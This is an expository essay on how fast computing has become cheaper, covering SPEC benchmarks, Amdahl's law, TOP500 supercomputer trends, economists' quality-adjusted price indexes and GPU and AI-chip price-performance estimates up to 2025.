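Speeds were still rising in the most recent data. Shape of Code's rate of 10.5 percent a year, a doubling time of about seven years, includes results up to 2025. Shape of Code's earlier post *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 scores from 2017 to 2024. The line rises by about 0.003 points a day, or 1.1 points a year. Because the gain in points is constant, percentage growth slows as scores rise, from 14 percent a year at a score of 8 to 9 percent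 at a score of 12.

Future scores will be harder to use as a measure of single-core speed. SPEC (2026) released a new edition with 52 benchmarks in May 2026. In the part that times one task at a time, more of the programs now run on several cores. A series that switches to this edition without correction could show an acceleration even if individual cores were no faster.

### Many cores and Amdahl's law

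In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-core projects and turned to chips with several cores. Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. The National Research Council reports that, with technology held constant, the power consumption of Intel's designs rose in proportion to their performance raised to the exponent 1.73. A core half as fast would need only 30 percent of the power. Three such cores would use 90 percent of the original power and do 1.5 times as much work.

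Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain that a single program gets from extra cores. If a fraction *p* of a program's running time can be divided equally among *n* cores and the rest must run on one core, then

- speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*]

If 90 percent of a program can run in parallel, four cores reduce its running time to 0.1 + 0.9 / 4 = 0.325 of the time on one core, so the program runs 3.1 times as fast. The growth rates below assume that the number of cores doubles every two years and that each core's speed stays the same.

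| Cores | Speed-up, 90% parallel | Yearly growth since the previous row | Speed-up, 99.9% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 35% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 30% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 24% | 7.9 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 17% | 15.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 10% | 31.0 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 6% | 60.2 |
| No limit | 10.0 | – | 1,000 |

The hardware improves at a constant rate throughout the table, but growth for the 90 percent program falls from 35 to 6 percent a year, while growth for the other program barely slows. A benchmark made up of programs like the 90 percent one would show progress slowing even if a chip's total computing speed kept doubling on schedule.

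Adding cores doesn't avoid the power problem. Hennessy's example is a 24-core Intel chip that uses 165 watts at 2.2 gigahertz. One core alone can run at 3.4 gigahertz, but running all 24 at that speed would take 255 watts. He estimates that a 64-core chip in a newer technology would need 250 watts at 4 gigahertz, so a limit of 180 watts would allow only 46 cores to run. By Amdahl's law, this limit affects highly parallel programs more. It reduces the speed-up of the 99.9 percent program from 60 to 44, but that of the 90 percent program only from 8.8 to 8.4.

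### The break in the supercomputer list

Performance growth also slowed in supercomputers, which run programs designed for thousands of cores. The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest machines twice a year by the FLOP/s they achieve on a standard test. The Next Platform (2019) reports that the speed of the machine in 500th place fell below its old exponential trend in June 2008, and that the combined speed of the whole list did so in June 2013. Khan et al. (2021), who analysed 10,709 entries from 1993 to 2019, also describe an inflection point in the list's performance growth.

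Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, attributes both breaks to the end of Dennard scaling. He attributes the five-year gap between them to differences between buyers. Companies own most of the machines near the bottom of the list. When new machines no longer offered the expected improvement for the money, companies delayed their purchases or bought smaller systems, and growth in that part of the list slowed almost at once.

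The largest machines dominate the combined speed, and most of them belong to government laboratories with steady budgets. Those laboratories saved for longer and then bought bigger systems. A laboratory that waits five years instead of four has 25 percent more to spend on its next machine, but it cannot keep lengthening the wait. The average age of a system on the list doubled from 7.6 months before 2008 to more than 15 months by 2013, then levelled off. Until then, larger purchases had hidden the slowdown in the combined speed.

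Growth in the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers slowed substantially after 2013. Vice reports a rise from 250 to 274 quadrillion FLOP/s in six months, or about 20 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for a doubling every two years. TOP500 notes that the total once grew somewhat faster than Moore's law, because buyers added more chips as well as better ones, but has since grown more slowly.

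The list is stronger evidence than SPEC scores of a slowdown in parallel computing, but it doesn't record prices. The 2008 break coincided with a recession, so lower spending could have caused the initial dip. But growth stayed slow long after the recession ended, which supports Strohmaier's explanation. If budgets grew at a steady rate throughout, speed per dollar must have grown more slowly. The Next Platform suggests that GPUs in the largest machines may have offset part of the slowdown in those years.

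### Speed per core and the cost of parallel work

Benchmarks provide strong evidence that single-core performance growth slowed in the 2000s. Several analyses of SPEC scores find the slowdown, it has a physical explanation, and growth has not returned to its old rate in almost two decades. SPEC scores don't measure price, but Thompson's slides include performance per dollar for microprocessors, which grew 48 percent a year in 1994–2004, 29 percent in 2004–08 and 8 percent in 2008–13. This suggests that price-performance growth also slowed for general-purpose processors, although economists disagree about how quickly Intel's prices fell in those years.

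Chips for parallel work faced the same limit on voltage but had other ways to improve. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compiles specifications for 2,102 general-purpose processors and 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. GPU FLOP/s per watt doubled every three to four years. This is close to what the formula for power predicts at constant voltage, where efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 every two years and so doubles in about four.

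GPU speed rose faster than efficiency. The power of the best GPUs doubled from about 150 to 300 watts, and clock speeds tripled from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. For a buyer who counts only the purchase price, a faster chip that uses more power is a gain in price-performance if it sells for the same price, although it costs more to run and cool. Gains from higher power and clock speeds have limits too, and the rise in power had slowed by about 2012. The speeds in the study are theoretical maximums, which real programs seldom reach.

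Sun and colleagues conclude that Dennard scaling broadly held until the newest chips in their data, which seems to contradict the other evidence. The disagreement is largely about definitions. They checked whether power per unit of area stayed roughly constant in finished products, and it mostly did. But designers can keep it constant by limiting clock speeds and switching off idle circuits, even when the voltage no longer falls. Constant power per unit of area therefore doesn't show that smaller transistors still bring the full gain in speed.

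Specialised chips can also do more arithmetic with the same energy. In Hennessy's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the control circuits of a general-purpose processor use 20 to 40 picojoules for each instruction. If one instruction could direct 100 multiplications for the same control energy, that energy would fall to at most 0.4 picojoules per multiplication. AI models are well suited to this approach because they need vast numbers of identical multiplications.

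Google's first TPU, a chip for running AI models that entered service in 2015, shows how little the speed of one core matters for such work. It ran at 700 megahertz, about a sixth of the clock speed of a fast general-purpose processor. But it had 65,536 units that could each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total in every clock cycle, for a total of 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second. Part of the improvement came from switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which brings a large gain only once. Adding more units can keep raising speed per dollar as long as the cost of each unit falls and the chip can supply them with power and data.

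## Economists' quality-adjusted price indexes

Economists start from prices rather than the benchmark scores engineers use, and they use quality-adjusted indexes to separate price changes from changes in quality. National accounts require this because they divide spending on computers into price and quantity, and a machine that costs the same as last year's but works twice as fast should count as a larger quantity.

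### Matched models and hedonic regressions

Suppose a chip with a performance score of 100 costs $300. A year later the manufacturer introduces a chip with a score of 200, also for $300.

A matched-model index compares the price of the same chip in two different years. Because the chip has not changed, any change in its price does not reflect a difference in quality. A new chip affects the index only indirectly, through the price of the old one. If the manufacturer has to halve the old chip's price to keep selling it, the index correctly falls by 50 percent.

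A hedonic index comes from a regression of price on product characteristics and year of sale. Suppose a chip with a performance score of 100 costs $300 in the first year, and a chip with a score of 200 costs $300 in the second. If data on many chips show that, within any one year, twice the performance costs twice as much, the second chip would have cost $600 in the first year. The quality-adjusted price has therefore halved.

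| Old chip's price in the second year | Matched-model index | Hedonic index, all prices | Hedonic index, new models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | −50% | −50% | −50% |
| $300 | 0% | −29% | −50% |

The methods agree when the old chip gets cheaper. If its price stays at $300, the matched-model index misses the whole gain. A hedonic index that includes both chips misses part of it, because it gives the overpriced old chip as much weight as the new one, even if hardly anyone still buys it.

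Hedonic indexes can also be wrong because the regression uses the wrong characteristics. If it uses clock speed instead of performance, and an older and a newer chip both run at 3 gigahertz, the index misses the newer chip's gain in performance. An index can also overstate the fall in prices. If the new chip is cheap partly because it lacks a feature that buyers value, and the regression leaves out that feature, the index counts the discount for the missing feature as a price cut.

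### Nordhaus's series and the official indexes

Nordhaus compared his price of computer power with five official series and two academic studies. He deflated them all by the same general price index and described the rates as logarithmic.

| Index | Period | Yearly fall in real price |
|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8% |
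| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Official, workstations and personal computers (producer prices) | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Official, semiconductors (producer prices) | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Academic studies of personal computers | 1989–99, 1990–98 | 38.3%, 37.2% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

(For computers and peripherals since 1969, Nordhaus's text gives 23 percent instead of 18.7.)

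Over the twelve years to 2002, a fall of 57.5 percent a year makes computing about 1,000 times cheaper, while 28.6 percent a year makes it only 31 times cheaper. The series also differ in how their rates changed. Compared with the whole period, Nordhaus's prices fell faster after 1990, while the official index for computers and peripherals fell slightly more slowly.

Nordhaus's first explanation is that official statisticians priced the parts of a computer instead of the work it does. In 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles US producer prices, designed a regression for desktop computers that included clock speed, memory, disk size and features such as a DVD drive and speakers, but no benchmark score. Such an index is accurate only if the price of each part reflects what the part adds to the computer's value for its user. The BLS dropped the regression after 2003, and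 its replacement did not measure performance either.

His second explanation, which he considers more important, is that computers increasingly do more than compute. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk, case, ports, software and assembly, which probably did not get cheaper as quickly as processing. If computation made up a quarter of the price and became 57.5 percent cheaper a year, the price of everything else would need to fall by only 19 percent a year for the whole machine to match the official decline of 28.6 percent.

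The second explanation could therefore account for the entire gap with personal computers. The official semiconductor index supports this explanation, since that index fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's price of computer power. An index for whole computers better measures what a household gets for its money. Nordhaus's measure is more suitable for a buyer who mainly wants arithmetic, though it slightly understates the decline because it uses the price of the whole machine. He estimates that leaving out the other parts would raise the rate of decline between 1965 and 2005 from 45 to 48 percent a year.

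### Faster falling chip prices in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, new generations of chip technology began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, credit the economist Dale Jorgenson with bringing this acceleration to economists' attention in 2001. Chip prices also began to fall faster. The longest record is for memory chips, where Flamm reports a matched-model index for DRAM:

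| Period | Yearly fall in DRAM prices | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–80 | 46% | 0.61 |
| 1980–85 | 43% | 0.57 |
| 1985–90 | 25% | 0.28 |
| 1990–95 | 17% | 0.19 |
| 1995–99 | 46% | 0.62 |

In data going back to 1974, the fall in memory prices in the late 1990s looks like a return to the old pace after a slow decade from 1985 to 1995. A series that began in 1990 would show a dramatic acceleration instead. The price-performance of the computers in Nordhaus's data improved fastest between 1985 and 1995.

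The faster technology cycle explains only part of the change. Shortening the cycle from three years to two raises the idealised annual fall in the cost of a transistor from 21 to 29 percent, but the annual fall in DRAM prices went from 17 to 46 percent. The rate at which prices fell also varied widely between 1974 and 1995, although the cycle lasted about three years throughout.

For processors, shrinking profit margins are another possible cause. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially while prices were falling rapidly. If a company went from charging five times its costs to charging three times, its prices would fall by 40 percent without any technical progress. Spread over five years, this one-time drop would add about 10 percent a year to the decline. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel therefore warn researchers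 against reading movements in chip prices as changes in the pace of technology, "even over moderately long periods."

### Did processor prices almost stop falling?

The BLS's producer price index for microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, by 26 percent a year from 2004 to 2009, and by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013.

Byrne and colleagues doubted that progress had slowed so much. Between 2004 and 2013, the performance of Intel's new desktop chips rose 29 percent a year on SPEC's throughput test, which runs several copies of a task at once, so its scores reflect the benefit of extra cores. The average posted price of a new chip fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of a slowdown toward the end. These figures imply that the price of a unit of performance fell 31 percent a year (1 − 0.89 / 1.29).

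Byrne and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how Intel set its posted prices. Every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60 percent of those introduced between 2004 and 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. Official statisticians use the matched-model method, which shows almost no change when old chips keep their prices, as in the second row of the two-chip example. To confirm this explanation, Byrne and colleagues built a matched-model index from Intel's price lists. It fell by 50, 23 and 5 percent a year over the three periods, nearly the same as the official index.

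Nobody outside Intel knows why it stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. It may have kept their actual prices high too, in which case buyers presumably moved to newer chips. Or it may have given large customers discounts that never appeared on the price list. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007.

Their solution was a hedonic index that uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. For each pair of neighbouring years, they estimated

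- ln *P* = *a* + *b* ln *S* + *dD*

where *P* is a chip's price, *S* is its SPEC score, and *D* is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient *d* is the change in the logarithm of price at a given performance. Joining up these yearly changes gave a fall of 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, seven times the official rate.

The result depends heavily on the choice of characteristics. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC score with clock speed, number of cores, power and other technical features, most of the slowdown reappeared. They attribute this to clock speed, which had stopped rising while performance kept rising.

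A fall of 42 percent also overstates how quickly performance per dollar improved. The index follows the price of a chip with a fixed score, and the fastest chips carry a premium that disappears once faster ones arrive. If a chip that is 10 percent faster costs 18 percent more (*b* is about 1.7), the same 29 percent growth in performance and 11 percent fall in price give a hedonic decline of 42 percent. Price divided by performance fell 31 percent, and this simpler figure is more relevant to forecasts of computing per dollar.

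Flamm thinks the slowdown was real. He built his own hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors with detailed chip characteristics, using both list and retail prices, and it also shows a marked slowdown. In his view, the contrary finding most likely comes from variables missing from the regression. A few characteristics explain 99 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but their importance differs greatly between benchmarks, so one score cannot represent what every buyer wants. Many of the same characteristics also affect production costs, and therefore prices, regardless of their effect on performance.

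He is also sceptical about hidden discounts, because the relation between Intel's list prices and those on a retail website did not change significantly after 2006. Byrne and colleagues reply that retail prices show only what small buyers pay.

Another weakness is that Byrne and colleagues could include only desktop models with SPEC scores, about half of the total. Between 2005–09 and 2010–13, the average launch price of models with scores fell from $415 to $210, while that of models without scores fell only from $207 to $170. Byrne and colleagues found similar price trends in the two groups using a matched-model index. But they argue that this method misses most of the gains that new models bring, so their check would not reveal whether the groups differed in those gains.

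Evidence from other chips supports Flamm. Five Korean and Japanese indexes for memory chips fell between 27 and 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011. From 2011 to 2016, one rose 2 percent a year and the others fell between 1 and 14 percent. Contract manufacturers were also struggling. A Samsung executive acknowledged that transistors cost more in the company's 14-nanometre generation, and the graphics chip designers Nvidia and AMD waited five years, until 2016, to move beyond 28 nanometres.

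Gains in processor price-performance probably did slow, but by much less than the official index suggests. With launch prices falling 11 percent a year, performance growth of 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 means that the price of a unit of performance fell about 37 percent a year. From 2004 to 2013 it fell 31 percent a year, although the switch to the throughput test in 2004 makes this later decline look somewhat faster than it was.

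### Coyle and Hampton's index for 2000–2022

Coyle and Hampton avoid the problem of old models by extending Nordhaus's method. They divide the cost of a processor by its SPEC score, using his assumptions about hourly cost. They link three editions of the benchmark through computers tested on both an older and a newer edition. Their prices are launch prices or archived retail prices from hardware websites. Like Nordhaus, they fit straight lines to the logarithm of the cost, and the lines meet at 2005 and 2015.

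Coyle and Hampton print their rates as base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so their "1.4 percent" a year is really about 3 percent. In ordinary percentages, the cost of computation changed as follows:

| Yearly change in cost | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number tasks, throughput | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| Whole-number tasks, one at a time | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| Floating-point tasks, throughput | −45% | −21% | −9% |
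| Floating-point tasks, one at a time | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| Average for general-purpose processors | −36% | −19% | −3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | −28% | −17% |

The average rate of decline in the table had already halved in 2005, and the change at that date is statistically significant on three of the four processor measures. This does not fit the abstract of their working paper, which dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, "but not earlier."

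Their performance figures, which leave out prices, fit the abstract better. On whole-number tasks run one at a time, performance growth dropped from 33 to 17 percent a year in 2005, which matches the usual date for the single-core slowdown. For many tasks run in parallel, growth in throughput rose that year from 32 to 42 percent and did not slow until 2015, when it fell to 20 percent.

The break in costs at 2005 also depends on where the joins are. In a robustness check, Coyle and Hampton placed them at 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead. With these joins, the average cost fell by 29 percent a year before 2006 and by 25 percent a year from 2006 to 2013, and the change at 2006 is not significant at the usual 5 percent level on any of the four measures. Costs rose by about 5 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, then fell by 14 percent a year until 2022. This version fits the data somewhat better on every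 measure, though it has an extra join, which helps the fit. It matches the claim of a slowdown in the mid-2010s, but also shows a partial recovery that the main version does not show.

The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), changed the date in its abstract to 2010. The data clearly show a slowdown between 2005 and 2015, but they are too sparse to date it more closely. Coyle and Hampton had thousands of performance scores for each measure but only 204 to 299 with prices.

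Some of Coyle and Hampton's prices look doubtful. Their cost of throughput fell more slowly after 2005 even though throughput rose faster, which implies that chip prices went from falling about 26 percent a year to rising 10 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the steady fall in Intel's desktop launch prices, although SPEC results come mostly from servers, whose chip prices may have moved differently. Coyle and Hampton also price a multi-chip machine at the full price of one chip times the number of chips, which probably overstates its cost. This matters most for tests that run one task at a time, where extra chips add to the price but may add little speed. Without the floating-point measure that shows rising costs, the average decline in cost after 2015 would be about 9 percent a year instead of 3.

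Their comparison with official statistics needs a correction too. In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, Hampton (2023) summarises the results by saying that processor computing became between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper in two decades, while the official index fell only threefold. But that index covers "other semiconductor devices," including parts such as wafers and heat sinks. The BLS's microprocessor index, which Byrne and colleagues studied, fell by 28 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, or about 70-fold in total.

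Cloud computing, where customers rent machines over the internet, shows a similar slowdown in the mid-2010s. Coyle and Hampton tracked two popular types of Amazon server in Britain from 2010 to 2022 and adjusted their hourly prices for inflation and hardware improvements. Hampton reports that the adjusted prices fell by more than 90 percent in a decade. The steepest fall came around the end of 2013, when new competitors entered the British market. Part of the decline may have been a one-time cut in margins, so the slower fall afterwards does not necessarily mean that hardware improved more slowly.

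Coyle and Hampton also combined general-purpose processors with GPUs. They measured GPU speed in 32-bit FLOP/s so that a switch to shorter number formats could not inflate the gains. Nobody had data on how much computing each type of chip did, so they tried three assumptions. With GPU shares from the TOP500 list of supercomputers, the combined cost fell by 13 percent a year after 2015. If the GPU share started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 percent a year, the cost fell by 4 percent a year. If the share instead grew by 30 percent a year, to about half of all computing, the cost fell by 17 percent a year, and only in this case did the slowdown after 2015 nearly disappear.

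Much of the faster decline under that assumption comes from the changing mix of chips. In the version with a join at 2017, the combined cost falls by 25 percent a year from 2017 to 2022, although the cost of each type of chip falls by less than 14 percent a year. The rest of the decline comes from moving work to GPUs, which had become cheaper, and that saving ends once the shares stop changing. Buyers that already do all their computing on GPUs, as most AI developers do, see their costs fall only as fast as GPUs improve.

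## Purchase prices of graphics processors and AI chips

Since 2017, published doubling times for GPU price-performance have ranged from 1.4 years to more than five. The studies covered many of the same cards, but differed in which others they included, whose prices they used and, above all, which kind of arithmetic they measured.

### Estimates from 2017 to 2022

In 2017 AI Impacts examined whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual pace. Using prices and theoretical speeds for Nvidia and AMD GPUs from Wikipedia, it found that the best available price-performance improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It checked this against archived lists from PassMark, which publishes prices alongside scores from its own speed tests, and found a tenfold gain every 12 years, or a doubling time of 3.7 years. AI Impacts estimated that a tenfold gain had taken about four years over the previous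 quarter-century.

Grace (2017) described the search for prices as "a real mess" and warned that noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress. That is a serious problem for this estimate, because the slow end of its range implied only half an order of magnitude of progress over the previous eight years.

Asya Bergal collected far more prices for AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), including 38,138 market prices for 352 GPUs. She first measured speed in FP32, the 32-bit format that most earlier GPU estimates used. On this measure, price-performance rose tenfold every 12.5 years at launch prices and every 17 years at market prices, equivalent to doubling times of about 3.8 and 5.1 years. She preferred the slower, market-price figure, but Epoch AI later listed her result as a doubling time of 4.4 years, about midway between the two.

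Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI (2022) merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, it was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13 because the sample was so small.

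| FP32 estimate | Years covered | Doubling time | Logarithmic rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, best value, market prices | 2011–20 | 5.1 years | 0.135 |
| AI Impacts, best value, launch prices | 2007–20 | 3.8 years | 0.184 |
| Epoch AI, best value each month | 2006–21 | 2.95 years | 0.235 |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–21 | 2.46 years | 0.282 |

The rate rises by about 0.05 at each step down the table, and each step has a different cause. Market prices give a slower trend than launch prices partly because the best market price in 2011 was already below the best launch price, so the market series starts lower. Cryptocurrency miners also pushed prices up in 2017, but ending the series in 2016 only shortens the 17-year figure to 16 years.

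The second step is probably due in large part to the periods covered. Bergal's data ended in January 2020, when the best launch value had not improved since 2017, while Epoch AI's data ran almost two years longer. A trend line that ends on a flat stretch is too shallow if progress then resumes. Bergal had noticed a similar pause between 2009 and 2011 and did not treat the new one as a slowdown.

In Epoch AI's data, typical graphics cards were catching up with the best ones in price-performance, as Moravec had seen among the computers of the 1990s. A similar shift may explain the faster trend for cards used by AI researchers. Their older cards offered middling value and their newer ones were among the best, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that laboratories had become better at choosing hardware. The two researchers settled on about 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time for price-performance.

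### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

The choice of arithmetic matters more than any of these differences. AI models can tolerate imprecise numbers, so GPU makers added support for FP16, a 16-bit format that halves the memory each number takes and needs smaller circuits. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in a single operation. Each core in the first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

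Using market prices from the same source, Bergal found that price-performance rose tenfold every 17 years for FP32 (doubling every 5.1 years), every 10 years for FP16 (doubling every 3.0 years), and every 4.5 years for the combined FP16 multiply-and-add that tensor cores perform (doubling every 1.4 years). She thought the two faster rates might reflect FP16 catching up as manufacturers gave it more of each chip, rather than more basic technical progress.

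Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reported that chips were about 10 times as fast in FP16 on tensor cores as in FP32 on ordinary circuits. Later Epoch AI figures gave an average of 11 times, or 13 times for 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia's widely used H100 was 59 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers than in FP32.

A trend line fitted across such a jump reports it as faster growth. For evenly spaced data covering *T* years, a one-time jump by a factor *J*, a fraction *f* of the way through, adds this much to the fitted logarithmic rate:

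- extra rate = 6 × *f* × (1 − *f*) × ln *J* / *T*

A tenfold jump ten years into an 18-year series adds 0.19 a year to the slope of the fitted line. A forecaster who extends that line assumes there will be another similar jump.

Different treatment of tensor cores appears to explain a large disagreement between two recent studies. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compiled specifications for 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They count tensor cores as soon as a chip has them, and find that FP16 speed grew 62 percent a year. Epoch AI keeps ordinary and tensor arithmetic in separate series, and finds that FP16 speed grew 36 percent a year. The logarithmic growth rates differ by 0.18 a year, and a tenfold jump in 2017 would be enough to produce that gap. The studies also cover different chips, since Epoch AI includes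 many that few people use for AI.

Del Sozzo and colleagues justify pooling ordinary circuits and tensor cores by noting that they compete for space on the same chip. That is a good reason to pool them when measuring what buyers gained, but a weaker reason to project the pooled rate forward, because tensor cores can replace ordinary circuits only once.

Measured price-performance improves even faster when chips are rated at shorter number formats. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted two trends to Epoch AI's prices for data-centre GPUs. The cost of a given speed fell 30 percent a year at FP16, and 41 percent a year when each chip was rated at the shortest format its tensor cores support. In logarithmic terms the rates are 0.36 and 0.53, so shorter formats account for about a third of the faster decline. The FP16 trend is equivalent to a 43 percent annual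 rise in speed per dollar, compared with 30 percent in Epoch AI's hardware database.

Even the FP16 trend includes the arrival of tensor cores. Zheng and colleagues give a cost of $92 per trillion FLOP/s for the V100 of 2017, the first Nvidia chip with tensor cores, and $16 for the B200 of 2024. The cost fell by only 22 percent a year between those two chips.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, combines all these gains. According to its 2024 version, performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that at least two of every four are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. Without the fourfold gain from shorter numbers and the doubling from skipped zeros, the improvement is about 130-fold,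 not adjusted for price.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025

The doubling times of 1.43 and 1.67 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues report in their abstract are for speed alone. Launch prices rose by 14.8 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar per year | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.4 years | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
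| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.7 years | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

These rates are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains per dollar were somewhat larger. For the most powerful GPU of each year, speed grew faster, but prices rose by 22.7 percent a year and the gains per dollar were two to three percentage points lower than for the whole range. Counting calculations that chips skip because they involve zeros would add eight or nine percentage points to the growth in speed per dollar.

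Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second, and it limits any program that needs a lot of data for each calculation. At the rates in the table, a dollar buys about 30 times as much FP16 arithmetic after ten years but only twice as much bandwidth. A buyer whose programs spend most of their time waiting for data would therefore benefit little from the gain in arithmetic.

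Growth per dollar was slow despite a big improvement in memory. In 2016 Nvidia began to use high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. This immediately raised the highest bandwidth in the data from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. But GPUs with the new memory also cost more, which cancelled most of the gain per dollar. Shorter number formats also help, since the same bandwidth can carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers.

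The speed of Nvidia's best chips at 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientists need, peaked with the H100 in 2022. The B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit circuits that AMD's best chip of that year is 63 times as fast at such work. Some of the gain in AI arithmetic came from cutting 64-bit hardware, and there is little left to cut.

### What buyers actually bought, 2023–2025

A list of models gives a chip that hardly sold the same weight as one that sold by the million. Epoch AI avoids this in its 2026 series by combining the price and speed of 24 AI chips with estimates of how many units of each were sold every quarter:

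- performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units) / sum of (price × units)

The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by spending rather than by the number of chips bought. If buyers spend $30 billion on a chip rated 2.33 and $10 billion on one rated 1.00, the average is 2.0.

Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 36,000 trillion either way. Using shorter numbers therefore raises a chip's score only if halving their length more than doubles its speed.

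Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year adjusted for inflation, or 45 percent unadjusted, but the growth was very uneven. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that began to replace Hopper, the H100's generation, in late 2024.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
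|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024, first | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024, third | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, first | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, third | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by about 6 percent a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025, with most of the switch complete, it grew by 2.5 percent, an annual rate of about 10 percent. So far, the pattern looks more like a one-time jump than a change in the growth rate.

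Better chips account for only part of the spurt. In early 2025 a tenth of spending went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and its sales had stopped by the end of the year. Without the H20, the average for the first quarter of 2025 would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60, and growth over the rest of the year would have been 33 percent instead of 45 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

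Twelve quarters of data are too few to establish a new long-run rate, because a new generation of chips arrives only about every two years. If a new generation arrived exactly every two years and doubled performance per dollar, the long-run rate would be a steady 41 percent a year. But a twelve-quarter series would show 29 percent a year if it included one changeover and 66 percent if it included two.

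Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year comes from bootstrap resampling, which redraws the existing data many times to see how much the estimate varies. This method can't account for how the next generation of chips will perform, so the uncertainty about the long-run rate is wider than the interval. The interval already includes the 41 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 over 18 years. The two estimates use different measures of performance, but comparing them shows no sign that growth sped up or slowed down after 2023.

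### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 with the P100 of 2016. After inflation, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an average gain of 49 percent a year over nine years, the same as the rate for 2023 to 2025.

Epoch AI's factor of 200 seems to include some benefit from shorter numbers after all. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the P100 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 304. The B300, the GPU on which the GB300 is built, scores 36,000 with 8-bit numbers, 118 times the P100's score. Its 4-bit circuits are unusually fast, at 14,000 trillion operations a second, and raise its score to 56,000, which is 184 times the P100's and the only result close to 200.

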